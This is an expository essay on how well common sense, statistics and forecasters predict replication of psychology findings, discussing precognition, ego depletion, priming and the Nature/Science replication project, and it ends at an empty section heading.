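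Replication Index's criticism that real effects can reverse too comes from Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist who runs the site. Schimmack (2026) calculates in *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates* that 25% of replications would reverse if every hypothesis were true but the studies had only about 10% power.

That scenario cannot be exactly right, since only about 10% of the replications would then have succeeded, and 25% did. But a mixture of strong and tiny effects fits the results. Suppose a fifth of the social findings had strong effects that replicators detect 90% of the time, and the rest had real but tiny effects that they detect 8% of the time. About a quarter of the replications would succeed and about a quarter would reverse, even though every hypothesis was true.

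Schimmack also looked at a later project, Many Labs 5, which repeated ten social psychology studies that had failed in the Reproducibility Project. Seven of its 30 replication estimates (23%) reversed, so the 2018 method implies that 46% of the effects were zero. But Schimmack estimated the average power of those replications at 17%, low enough to produce that many reversals even if every effect were real. His upper limit on the share of false positives ranges from 11% to 100%, so these data are not enough to determine how many of the effects were zero.

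Wilson and Wixted's 2023 model is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 estimate. If 91% of significant results were correct, as in that model, only about 5 of 97 replications should have found an effect in the opposite direction, but the Collaboration counted 17. Either more of the original findings were false than the model implies, or many of the real effects were much smaller than it assumes.

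This dispute makes little difference to a forecaster, because a replication of a tiny effect usually fails, just as a replication of no effect does. It matters more for interpreting a failure. If Schimmack is right, a sceptical reader who predicted that a surprising finding would not replicate may have been right about the replication but wrong about the direction of the effect.

### Whether sensitivity to context explains the failures

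Some psychologists think that many of the original findings were true in their own setting but did not carry over to a different time, place or group of people. Jay Van Bavel and colleagues at New York University made this case in *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility* (2016). Trained raters who did not know the replication results judged how likely each of the 100 research topics was to depend on context, such as culture, location or period. Topics with higher ratings replicated less often, even after the researchers adjusted for effect size and statistical power.

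Yoel Inbar, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, replied that the link between context ratings and replication may be spurious. Raters saw social psychology topics as more dependent on context than cognitive ones, and social findings replicated less often, whatever the reason, which alone would produce a correlation across the whole set. When Inbar controlled for field, context ratings no longer predicted success. Van Bavel and colleagues answered that social findings may replicate less often because they depend more on context, in which case controlling for field removes what they were trying to explain.

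The ratings are consistent with both positions, so choosing between them takes new experiments. Many Labs 5 comes closest to providing these. It ran the ten failed studies with both the Reproducibility Project's protocols and protocols revised in consultation with the original authors. If a poor fit to the setting had caused the failures, the revised protocols should have produced larger effects, but the effects were about as small as before. Ten studies are few, and a revised protocol cannot recreate the conditions of 2008, but the result counts against context as the main explanation.

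Wilson and Wixted allow for a weaker version of the idea. An original study may owe part of its effect to lucky details, such as the particular words the researchers drew at random from a dictionary. Studies with helpful details are more likely to reach significance, and a replication with new words loses that help. When they added a modest loss of this kind to their 2023 model, the expected replication rate fell from 58% to 45%, closer to the observed 36%, with 91% of the original findings still true. The explanation applies to cognitive psychology as much as to social psychology.

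Inbar's objection also applies to the surprise ratings. If raters found social topics both more surprising and more dependent on context, both ratings might mostly measure the difference between fields, and neither would help a forecaster who already knows which journal a study comes from.

### Design, effect size and sample size

Most research on what predicts replication reuses the 2015 findings, so its conclusions may reflect peculiarities of that one set of studies. *Eleven years of student replication projects provide evidence on the correlates* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) reports a separate set. Students in a graduate methods course at Stanford each repeated a published experiment of their choice, usually online and on a limited budget. The median replication had 86% as many participants as the original. Raters judged 49% of the 176 replications successful.

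Studies that tested the same people in every condition scored 65% on average, against 36% for studies that compared different groups. Testing the same people keeps differences between individuals from blurring the comparison. Studies that used several stimuli or scenarios per condition scored 59%, against 36% for those that used only one. Social psychology again scored lower than cognitive psychology, at 36% against 58%.

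These features overlap, because cognitive psychologists more often use repeated measurements on the same people. When Boyce and colleagues considered the predictors together, larger original effects and same-person designs stood out. The students did not rate surprise, so these data can't show how well it would have predicted replication. But the correlation for same-person designs was 0.33, somewhat stronger than the correlation for surprise ratings in 2015, and readers can identify the design from the methods section without relying on intuition about human nature.

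Sample size alone is a poor guide to whether a finding will replicate, although large samples are popularly taken as a sign of quality. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined 307 pairs of original and replication studies, 96 of them from the Reproducibility Project. The size of the original sample had almost no correlation with replication success (−0.02), while effect size had a modest one (0.21). Replicators chose these studies for many different reasons, so the figures may not hold for psychology as a whole.

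Researchers with large samples tend to study small effects. The correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.49, so the smaller effects roughly offset the extra power from more participants. When Li and colleagues held effect size constant, larger samples did predict successful replication.

They also asked 215 professional psychologists which features of a study best indicate that it will replicate, and the psychologists ranked sample size highest. Adding participants to a study always makes a real effect easier to detect, but comparing different studies by sample size fails because they differ in many other ways. A forecaster should therefore look at sample size and effect size together. The p value depends on both, which may be why it predicted replication slightly better than either in 2015.

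## Precognition and ego depletion: an implausible and a plausible finding that both failed

In 2011, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the three journals that the Reproducibility Project sampled, published a paper by Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, reporting that people can sense future events. Few psychologists believed the claim, and it failed to replicate, as the common-sense rule predicts. Ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, matches what most people feel at the end of a hard day, but its laboratory effect also almost vanished when large teams tested it.

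### The curtain experiment

In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) described nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Most of the experiments reversed the timing of a well-known psychological effect, so that people responded before the event that normally causes the response.

In the best-known experiment, 100 students each made 36 guesses. For each guess, a student saw two curtains on a screen and clicked on the one that seemed to have a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its side only after the click, so a student could beat chance only by sensing the future. Some of the pictures were erotic, because Bem reasoned that anticipating sexual opportunities would have helped people's ancestors reproduce.

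Students found the erotic pictures 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01) and the other pictures 49.8% of the time. Over 1,560 erotic trials, they made about 828 correct guesses, compared with the 780 expected by chance, or roughly one extra correct guess for every two students. The average effect across the nine experiments was d = 0.22, and eight of the nine gave a significant result.

Bem knew many of his colleagues would doubt his evidence for precognition. He cited a 1979 survey of 1,100 American professors in which 34% of the psychologists called psychic abilities impossible, compared with 2% of the other professors. No accepted physical theory allows a future event to influence a present guess.

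Even so, low prior odds do not justify ignoring the paper. Suppose a sceptic puts the odds of precognition at one to a million. At the multiplier of 10 from the first section, the eight significant results multiply those odds by 100 million, and the one failure roughly halves them. The sceptic should then think precognition about 50 times more likely to be real than not. To keep disbelieving, the sceptic has to start from much lower odds or doubt that the false-positive rate was really 5%.

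Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who ran the Beatles demonstration, soon gave a good reason to doubt Bem's evidence. Pocket's *Daryl Bem Proved ESP Is Real*, a reprint of a 2017 magazine article by Daniel Engber, describes their 15,000 simulations, which showed that combining several questionable research practices could push the false-positive rate above 60%. At 60%, one significant result multiplies the odds that precognition is real by at most 1.7, and eight multiply them by at most about 60. A sceptic who started at one to a million would end, at best, at about one to 17,000.

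### How eight experiments out of nine could succeed

Bem's design allowed such practices. In 40 of the curtain sessions students saw erotic, negative and neutral pictures, and in the other 60 they saw erotic and positive ones. E.J. Wagenmakers, the Amsterdam methodologist who later worked on the experiment with laypeople, objected that Bem could have looked for an effect in any of these categories. If an effect in any of the four would have counted as a success, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%, even with no other flexibility in the analysis. Bem presented the erotic pictures as his main hypothesis, but nobody can check whether he settled on it before seeing the data, because he did not register a plan. Journal editors at the time would not have expected him to.

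Bem also told Engber that if an experiment "just wasn't going anywhere" he would abandon it and start again with changes, and that he had not kept close track of the ones he dropped.

Ulrich Schimmack thought that eight successes in nine experiments were too many. If the true effect were d = 0.22, an experiment with 100 people would succeed about 70% of the time on Bem's one-sided test, and at least eight of nine would succeed about one time in five, which would not be surprising. But published effects are usually inflated, and if the true effect were d = 0.1, the chance of at least eight successes would be below one in 5,000. *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (Replication Index, 2018) includes Schimmack's 2018 letter asking the journal to withdraw the paper.

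Reviewers had seen nothing unusual in the methods. Lee Ross, a Stanford psychologist and close friend of Bem's who reviewed the paper, did not believe in precognition, but he told Engber that the level of proof was "ordinary" for the field and that the normal rules required acceptance. The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes that the work was ever of high quality, and in *Daryl Bem and Arthur Conan Doyle* (2017) he ranks it with the field's famously bad papers. Ross and Gelman can both be right, because a study could follow the customs of 2010 closely and still be very weak evidence.

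### Repeating Bem's experiments

Bem shared his materials and asked other researchers to repeat his work, which was rare then, and some had already begun. In *Correcting the Past*, Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012) repeated two of his experiments, in which people saw 48 words, recalled as many as they could, and then practised 24 of them, picked at random by a computer. Bem had found that people recalled more of the words they were about to practise.

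Galak and colleagues ran the procedure seven times with 3,289 people, and did not look at the data until they had finished collecting them. In one experiment they added a group that practised before the test, to check that people taking part online paid enough attention for practice to help. They found no sign of precognition. When they pooled every known attempt to replicate the two experiments, the average effect was d = 0.04, no different from zero. In FORRT's replication atlas, the page for Bem's paper, *Feeling the future*, lists eight replications, of which seven failed and one had mixed results.

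Bem responded with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and found a positive effect. For the curtain experiment alone, it covered 14 studies with 863 people and gave an effect size of d = 0.14. Wagenmakers noted that the effect would have disappeared if Bem had counted only the replications that came after his own studies.

Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, tried to break this deadlock with the Transparent Psi Project. They invited 29 experts, including Bem, to agree on a protocol for repeating the curtain experiment. Fifteen of the experts believed Bem's interpretation and 14 did not. Before anyone collected data, the panel approved the conclusion that would be drawn from each possible result. Participants' guesses went straight from their screens to a public archive, which showed the results as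 they came in. Experimenters had to film themselves running a practice session correctly, and outside auditors checked the software and the data.

In ten laboratories, 2,115 people made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89% of the time. They made about 40 fewer correct guesses than chance predicts, whereas at Bem's rate they would have made about 1,160 more. The study had more than a 95% chance of detecting a true rate of 51%.

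Some parapsychologists argue that an average of 50% can hide two groups, people with a talent for precognition and people who are consistently wrong. If so, a person who did well on the odd-numbered trials should also have done well on the even-numbered ones. Kekecs and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two scores (0.03). Participants did no better with experimenters who believed in the paranormal than with sceptical ones. The researchers did not rule out precognition in general, but they concluded that Bem's original result was probably an artefact.

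A much larger follow-up shows how a surprising result can survive one preregistered replication and still be wrong. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, used the same procedure online with 26,483 people. In the first study people did not beat chance, but when the researchers looked at the data again they noticed that the rate was slightly below it, at 49.48%. Reliably scoring below chance would also require knowledge of the future. They registered a prediction that the rate would again be below chance and ran a second study with 127,000 erotic trials, in which it was 49.65% (p = 0.013). In the third study, with 217,800 trials, the rate was back to about chance, at 50.07%.

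Even for precognition, the easiest case for the common-sense rule, it is not clear that ordinary intuition would have predicted the failure to replicate. Participants in the Transparent Psi Project rated their belief in extrasensory perception at an average of 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 5. They had volunteered for a study of the subject, so they may be more credulous than most people. Still, the strongest objection to Bem's claim comes from specialist knowledge of physics and of a long record of failed experiments.

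### Social priming

Specialists were less sceptical of social priming, the claim that small cues, such as words or objects, change people's later behaviour without their noticing. In the most famous example, from 1996, John Bargh and his colleagues at New York University asked students to unscramble sentences. Students whose sentences contained words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle", then walked down the corridor more slowly than the others.

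In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues in Brussels repeated the experiment with more people and timed them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The words made no difference to how fast people walked. The researchers then ran it again and told some of the experimenters to expect slow walkers. This time, participants who had read the words walked more slowly, but only if their experimenter expected it, so the original result may have been partly due to how the experimenters behaved.

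The experiment with Rodin's *The Thinker*, which failed to replicate, rested on a similar idea. Priming with flags and with money also replicated poorly. In September 2012 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned colleagues that he saw "a train wreck looming".

Most people outside psychology would probably have found the walking experiment far-fetched, but many social psychologists had read so many similar papers that it no longer surprised them.

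### Ego depletion

The theory of ego depletion holds that every act of self-control draws on one limited resource, so people who have just resisted a temptation have less self-control left afterwards. Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced it in 1998 with an experiment in which hungry students sat in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. The researchers let some of them eat the biscuits, told others to eat only radishes, and gave a third group no food. All the students then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. Those who had eaten radishes gave up after about eight minutes, while the other two groups kept going for about twenty.

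Many psychologists adopted the method, which needs only a tiring task followed by an unrelated task to measure how much self-control is left. The theory spread through social psychology, and some researchers proposed that the resource was glucose, but later meta-analyses cast doubt on this. The first large meta-analysis of the depletion effect, from 2010, covered 198 comparisons and found a reliable, medium-sized effect.

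*Cognitive Reserve?*, a review from December 2024, describes how Evan Carter and Michael McCullough then obtained the data from the individual studies and found strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes and not failures. When small studies are published only if they find an effect, they show larger effects than big studies do. Carter and McCullough used this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Their estimate was close to zero, and slightly in the opposite direction from the predicted effect.

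Such corrections are rough and can remove too much. Better evidence required new experiments with plans fixed in advance. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues reported the first large one in 2016, in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*. Martin Hagger had led the meta-analysis that supported the effect, so he was unlikely to be biased against it. In 23 laboratories, 2,141 people did a computer task in which they had to press a key when a word contained the letter "e". Half had to hold back if another vowel was close to the "e", which takes more self-control. Everyone then did a second demanding task. Hagger and colleagues found an effect of d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

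Baumeister and his long-time collaborator Kathleen Vohs replied that the test had used the wrong task. In earlier experiments, people first practised crossing out every "e" until it became a habit, and then had to resist the habit. Without the practice, they argued, there was little to resist. *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, in Discover, conceded that psychologists had used this version of the task less than older ones, but doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned it if the results had been positive. The doubt is fair, because people who know a result look for facts that explain it. But a late objection can still be correct, and the way to find out was to let the theory's defenders choose the tasks.

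Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two procedures intended to tax self-control. The effect was d = 0.06 and not significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of around d = 0.30, the size they had specified in advance.

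Other analyses by Vohs and colleagues gave defenders of ego depletion some support. When they put back the participants their plan had excluded, the effect was d = 0.08 and statistically significant. It also seemed larger among people who said they felt more fatigued. These analyses were exploratory, though, and if the first task changed how tired people felt, sorting them by tiredness undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable.

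A replication the same year partly succeeded. A preregistered experiment had found a medium-sized effect after people did the Stroop task, in which they name the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), 12 laboratories repeated that experiment and found a significant but much smaller effect of d = 0.10, which rose to 0.16 after they excluded people who might have responded at random in the second task.

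| Test | Laboratories | People | Effect (d) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | No |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 | No |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | Yes |

One test counts as a successful replication and the other two as failures, but with samples of this size, chance could easily explain the small differences between the three estimates. If we weight the results by the number of people and ignore differences between laboratories, the average is about d = 0.06, with an interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.11. So there may be a real effect, but a tiny one. At that size, a person who has just exerted self-control would do worse than a rested person about 52% of the time, compared with 64% for a medium effect.

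A researcher needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.06. A replication with 100 in each group would succeed about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if the effect were zero.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Psychologists still disagree about what remains of the theory. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards*, from January 2025, cites recent meta-analyses that find a negligible effect after correction for publication bias, as well as preregistered experiments that found effects smaller than expected but significant.

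Researchers who apply the theory have been slower to change. A June 2025 meta-analysis, *How does ego depletion reduce sports performance in athletes?*, takes the effect for granted in its title. *A systematic review of ego depletion phenomenon in group-based hierarchical relations*, published that December, also takes it for granted, assuming that attention, willpower and cognitive energy are limited resources. In April 2026, *The impact of negative emotions on organizational citizenship behavior* used ego depletion to explain how employees' negative feelings affect their behavior at work.

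The 2024 paper *Ego-depletion and motor skill performance under pressure* does give a reason for keeping the resource theory, which is that its rivals, such as the proposal that effort shifts motivation and attention, do not have enough replicated support either. This would be a good argument if everyone agreed that the effect existed and disputed only its cause. But the rivals were also proposed to explain why people do worse on the second task, and if people hardly do worse at all, the rivals' lack of support is no reason to keep the resource theory.

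### The identifiable victim effect

Another plausible finding has failed to replicate in a large study. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 2007 that people give more to one person they can picture than to a large number they cannot. They paid people for filling in a questionnaire, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version of the letter described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and another gave statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa. People who read about Rokia gave more than twice as much.

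Anyone who has seen a charity's posters will find this effect easy to believe. But when Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the study in 2023 with about 1,000 people, those who read about Rokia gave no more than those who read the statistics. This is only one replication, and people answering an online survey may not treat a request for money as they would in person. The result is much stronger evidence against the effect as Small and her colleagues measured it than against all appeals that show a child's face.

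### A phenomenon and its laboratory version

The original studies of precognition and ego depletion were much alike. Bem tested 100 students in the curtain experiment, and Baumeister's group tested 67, divided into three groups, in the radish experiment. Neither team registered its plans. Successful results accumulated in both fields until researchers tested far more people under rules they could not change afterwards. Of the warning signs in Lindsay's list, small samples applied to both findings but surprise applied only to precognition, so a reader who relied on surprise alone would have had no reason to doubt ego depletion.

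Surprise also affected how soon researchers checked each finding. Galak and Nelson had data against Bem's memory experiment in October 2010, before his paper was in print. The first large preregistered test of ego depletion came 18 years after the radish experiment. In the meantime, hundreds of researchers built on a result that seemed too sensible to need checking. A plausible false finding therefore does more harm than an absurd one, even if it is less common.

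Common sense may not have been wrong about ego depletion. People know from long shifts, broken nights and whole days of being patient with others that effort is tiring. The laboratory claim was that a few minutes of one task would measurably harm performance on an unrelated task straight afterwards. Hardly anyone has experience of that, because people rarely measure their performance over such short periods outside a laboratory. The large replications tested the laboratory claim, not the belief that a long day wears people out.

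With an implausible finding, doubt about the phenomenon applies in full to every study of it. If people cannot sense the future, then students cannot do it with curtains, word lists or anything else. A specific effect can't be more probable than the general claim it depends on, but it can easily be much less probable. Someone who is 95% sure that effort tires people might reasonably give a one-in-three chance to the claim that five minutes of effort measurably worsens performance on a puzzle. This is a good reason to trust the first half of the common-sense rule, that implausible findings will fail to replicate, more than the second, that plausible ones will replicate. The main exception is a flaw that replicators copy along with the method, such as an experimenter whose expectations influence the participants, because an effect can then replicate even though the phenomenon does not exist.

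Common sense might have been a better guide to ego depletion if readers had considered the size of the effect, but most considered only whether its direction was plausible. The students who ate radishes gave up in less than half the time the other students took. If resisting biscuits for a few minutes reduced persistence that much, people who had skipped a second helping at breakfast would struggle to get through the morning's work.

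Reversing the result, as Lazarsfeld did, would have helped too. Suppose the researchers had reported that students who resisted the biscuits worked longer on the puzzles. Readers would have found this obvious, since the students were already in the habit of being disciplined. Nor would it have surprised them to read that eating radishes instead of biscuits made no difference. The opposite of the charity-letter finding also sounds obvious, because it seems natural to give more when millions of people need help. With precognition, only the absence of an effect sounds obvious, and the replications found no effect.

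## Guessing the outcomes of experiments published in Nature and Science

A fair test of common sense needs findings that nobody picked for their outcomes, unlike famous cases such as precognition and ego depletion. One such set is the 21 social science experiments that Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. Thirteen of them (62%) replicated. Researchers bet on the outcomes, members of the public guessed them in an online quiz, and psychologists in Amsterdam asked laypeople about many of the same findings.

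### The 21 experiments

Camerer and colleagues looked for experiments published in Nature and Science from 2010 to 2015 that compared two or more treatments, used students or other easily recruited adults, needed only an ordinary laboratory and reported a significant result. They included every paper that qualified and repeated the first experiment in each that had a significant treatment effect. The Reproducibility Project had used the last experiment, and Camerer and colleagues worried that if this became the custom, authors would start putting their safest experiment at the end.

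The replication teams also recruited far more people than the original researchers, because published effects are usually inflated. Each team first collected enough data for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. If the result was not significant, the team collected more data until it had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Detecting an effect that small takes about four times as many people as detecting the full effect. On average, the replications had about five times as many participants as the originals.

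These large samples make the failures easier to interpret than those of 2015. Effects averaged about 74% of their original size in the 13 successful replications and 0.3% in the eight failures. Someone who predicted a failure in this set was therefore usually right that there was little or no effect, not just that a small one would be hard to detect.

Some of the original researchers objected to the replications of their work. People normally justify a choice to themselves by coming to like the chosen option more, and one experiment had found that washing their hands stops them from doing this. Participants ranked music albums before and after choosing one. The replicators mistakenly kept the albums in the same order both times, which may have helped people remember their first ranking. Camerer and colleagues accepted that this could have mattered but thought it unlikely. Their participants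 did come to like the chosen album more, and hand-washing did not reduce this effect.

In another experiment, people who had few chances to guess letters in a game like *Wheel of Fortune* then did worse on an attention task. The researchers took this as evidence that scarcity uses up attention. After the replication failed, they repeated all five experiments in their paper. The letter-guessing result failed again, but the result they considered most important, that scarcity leads people to borrow too much, replicated. Someone who correctly predicted the letter-guessing failure would have been wrong to dismiss the whole paper.

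### The researchers' forecasts

Before the results were public, researchers estimated in a survey the chance that each finding would replicate, then traded in a prediction market. A contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.70 can be read as a 70% probability. The organisers exchanged the tokens for money at the end. They kept the prices from everyone running the experiments so that the forecasts could not influence the results.

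Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) report in *Predicting replicability* that the prediction market and the survey each classified 18 of the 21 findings correctly, counting a market price of at least 0.50 as a prediction of success. Someone who predicted success every time would have got 13 right. The average market price was 0.63, very close to the 62% of findings that replicated.

The forecasters did not have to rely on common sense, though. They were mostly academics, and they had links to the original papers and the detailed replication plans. They could see the original p values and sample sizes, so their success shows that the published information was enough to sort these findings, but not how much they relied on intuition about people.

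### The quiz

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours turned the 21 experiments into an online quiz. According to Clearer Thinking (2018), a website that offers the quiz, players read a short description of each experiment and a few details of its methods, guess whether it replicated, and can compare their guesses with those of social scientists. A correct guess earns two points and "don't know" earns one, for a maximum of 42.

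Two players on a discussion forum reported that the quiz gave the average score as 71% to 75%. That is well below the researchers' 86% and not much above the 62% a player would get by answering "yes" to everything. Six players posted their own scores there, ranging from 30 to 39 points. Two who used only the descriptions both got 39, while two who relied mainly on p values got 31 and 34. These are too few people to show that intuition beats statistics, and those who score well are more likely to post.

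### Falkovich's four rules

Jacob Falkovich, who writes a blog called Put a Number on It, did well in the quiz and explained his method in a post titled *The Scent of Bad Psychology*. He thinks that anyone can guess with close to 90% accuracy by following four rules:

1. If the p value is 0.049, the study is fake.
2. "If the purported effect sounds implausible, it is."
3. If the researchers seem to have tried 20 different things to get a significant result, they did.
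4. If a finding is sexy, meaning likely to get into the *New York Times* or a TED talk, it is probably false.

Only the second rule is pure common sense. The first and third are about statistics, and the fourth is mostly about which findings journals and newspapers reward. A high score from using all four together does not show how well the second works alone.

The first rule is sensible, but Falkovich's argument for it has a flaw. If a treatment does nothing, the p value falls between 0.045 and 0.05 in only one study in 200. Even when the effect is real and of the size most likely to produce such a value, this happens in only about one study in 60. Falkovich argues that a researcher who keeps trying new analyses until one is significant will almost always stop in that range, so a p value of 0.049 is 60 to 200 times more likely to come from such a researcher than from an honest one.

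But the studies in the quiz had all reached significance, which changes the comparison. Among significant results, about one in 10 falls in that range if the treatment does nothing, and about one in 28 if there is a real effect of the size he assumes. The ratio is therefore at most 10 to 28. That is still a strong reason for suspicion, and both quiz studies with a p value just under 0.05 failed to replicate.

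Falkovich suggests that readers apply the second rule by imagining that they are taking part in the study. He also imagines a psychologist trying to explain the hand-washing experiment to the writer Nassim Taleb's grandmother, who finds it ridiculous. The table shows the six findings he discusses in most detail.

| Finding | Why Falkovich accepted or rejected it | Replicated? |
|---|---|---|
| People would rather watch television for 12 minutes than be alone with their thoughts | It matches everyday experience | Yes |
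| People who imagine eating an M&M 30 times then eat fewer M&Ms | He could feel his attitude to the sweets change | Yes |
| People automatically keep track of what others believe, much as they do with their own beliefs | It is too dull to attract attention | Yes |
| Washing their hands stops people from justifying a choice | It sounds absurd | No |
| A job candidate seems better to someone holding a heavier clipboard | It relies on priming, and the researchers seemed to have tried many measures | No |
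| People who experience simulated poverty do worse on an attention task | It suits a popular political message | No |

All six of his verdicts were right, but he chose them to illustrate his rules. An accuracy close to 90% means he got about two of the 21 wrong, and he doesn't discuss those.

The last finding in the table is the *Wheel of Fortune* experiment under another description. It sounds plausible that the stress of poverty makes it hard to concentrate, and Falkovich needed his fourth rule to reject the finding. It is much easier to doubt that a few minutes of a word game with too few guesses makes people less attentive. The second rule can therefore give opposite answers for the same experiment, depending on whether the description gives the researchers' interpretation or what the participants did. Falkovich notes that the "poor" players did better in the replication, and that the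 difference was almost significant. That result is also easy to explain, because having few guesses could make people concentrate.

One of Falkovich's commenters also pointed out that he treats long words in an abstract as a sign of nonsense, even though the dull finding about other people's beliefs, which replicated well, was described in very technical language.

### Plausible in either direction

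Falkovich admits that he might not have guessed that imagining M&Ms would make people want fewer of them. He would also have believed the experiment if it had found that people ate more. His sense that the finding was plausible therefore fails the reversed-result check from Lazarsfeld's list and gives no evidence about the direction of the effect.

Common sense could help a reader predict a replication even if it doesn't tell him the direction of the effect. Suppose he is confident that imagining 30 sweets changes people's appetite but doesn't know whether it increases or reduces it. A reasonably strong original study will usually get the direction right. Someone who thinks the weight of a clipboard has no effect on how people judge a job candidate has much less reason to trust the data, because any difference is probably due to chance. It may therefore be more useful for a forecaster to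 ask whether the treatment would do anything than whether the reported direction sounds right.

People can easily imagine an effect once somebody has suggested it. Falkovich tells his readers that they can almost certainly feel their attitude towards M&Ms changing, but by then they have read what the experiment found.

### Were the editors worse at guessing?

Falkovich concludes that if ordinary readers can guess with almost 90% accuracy, so could the editors of *Nature* and *Science*, who managed only 62%. One of his commenters replied that this is unfair because readers judged papers the journals had already accepted, whereas editors had to judge every submission.

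Some arithmetic supports the commenter's point. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 150 report real effects, and its editors judge 90% of papers correctly. They accept 135 of the 150 sound papers and 85 of the 850 unsound ones. About 61% of the accepted papers are sound, which is close to the actual replication rate, even though the editors are as accurate as Falkovich says he is.

This can't be the whole explanation, however, because readers could still sort the accepted papers fairly well. If editors had already used common sense to filter the submissions, they would have removed most of the papers it can identify as unlikely to replicate, leaving readers little to go on. The readers' success suggests that the editors either did not ask how plausible the findings were or cared more about how interesting they would be if true. Another commenter pointed out that the editors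 could have given the papers a second look.

### Forecasts by 233 laypeople

A quiz attracts people who enjoy guessing and collects little information about them. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers ran a more controlled test in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small tasks for pay), social media and their university's pool of first-year psychology students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. They analyzed responses from 233 people, none of whom had a doctorate in psychology.

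The participants judged 27 findings, some from the *Nature* and *Science* project and others from Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 classic and more recent findings in many laboratories. For each finding, they read a short, plain description of the question, method and result, then said whether they thought it would replicate and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. Of the participants, 123 saw only the descriptions, while the other 110 also saw the Bayes factor for the original evidence, with an explanation such as "moderate evidence".

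People who saw only descriptions of the findings were right 59% of the time, or about 16 of the 27 findings on average. Those who also saw the strength of the evidence were right 67% of the time, or about 18 findings. Since 14 of the findings replicated, someone who predicted that every finding would replicate would have been right 52% of the time. Reading the descriptions therefore added about two correct answers to this baseline, and seeing the strength of the evidence added about two more.

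The group as a whole did much better than its average member. Bayesian Spectacles' *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, a summary by the researchers, sorts the findings by the average confidence of all 233 people:

| Findings | Number | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Most people expected success | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Opinion was divided | 13 | 5 (38%) |
| Most people expected failure | 4 | 0 (0%) |
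| All findings | 27 | 14 (52%) |

If someone picked ten of the 27 findings at random, the chance that nine or more had replicated would be about 0.3%. The chance that four findings picked at random had all failed would be about 4%, so the evidence about the distrusted findings is weaker.

The table is consistent with an average accuracy of 59%. Suppose that 70% of people judged correctly on each of the 13 findings where the majority was right, 30% on the one trusted finding that failed to replicate, and half on each of the 13 where opinion was divided. The average accuracy would then be 59%. When many people vote, a moderate majority is enough to identify the right answer, even if 30% of them are wrong.

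The averages in the table include the 110 people who had seen the strength of the evidence, so the pattern does not come from intuition alone. The researchers also drew the boundaries between the groups after they had the ratings, based on where people agreed. Still, moving a boundary by one or two findings would not remove the contrast between the trusted and distrusted findings.

The participants were also too optimistic. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou told Social Science Space that laypeople expected around 75% of findings to replicate. The researchers suggested that this figure might be closer to the truth for newer research, because psychologists have improved their methods. A forecaster should therefore use laypeople's ratings to rank findings and take the overall success rate from elsewhere.

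### What laypeople trusted and distrusted

Singal (2019), in *Want to know whether a psychology study will replicate?*, gives examples of the findings that laypeople trusted most and least. They put high trust in the claims that people are less willing to give to a charity when much of their donation would pay for administration, and that the body shows more clearly than the face whether someone is feeling intense joy or intense distress. Both findings replicated. Laypeople put little trust in the hand-washing and *Wheel of Fortune* experiments, and they trusted the one with Rodin's *The Thinker* least of all.

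The only one of the ten trusted findings that failed to replicate was from a 2012 experiment by Cameron Anderson and colleagues on the local-ladder effect, their name for the way people's standing in their own social groups influences their well-being. Participants read about a person and thought about how they resembled or differed from that person. One group read about someone respected and liked by everyone in their social circles, and the other read about someone respected and liked by nobody in theirs. Participants who compared themselves with the respected person reported lower well-being.

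Laypeople probably believed this because most people have felt worse about their own life after hearing about someone more successful. But the opposite would also have sounded obvious, because admirable people can be inspiring, and so would the idea that reading about a stranger makes no difference. As with ego depletion, everyday experience differs from the experiment, because people's sense of low standing comes from years among friends or colleagues rather than from a few minutes spent comparing themselves with an invented person.

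People could more easily judge the charity experiment from their own experience. Someone who reads that donors dislike paying for administration can ask how they would react to the same information, and the experiment measured that choice. This may be why intuition worked better there, though a single pair of findings isn't enough to prove it.

### The original abstracts

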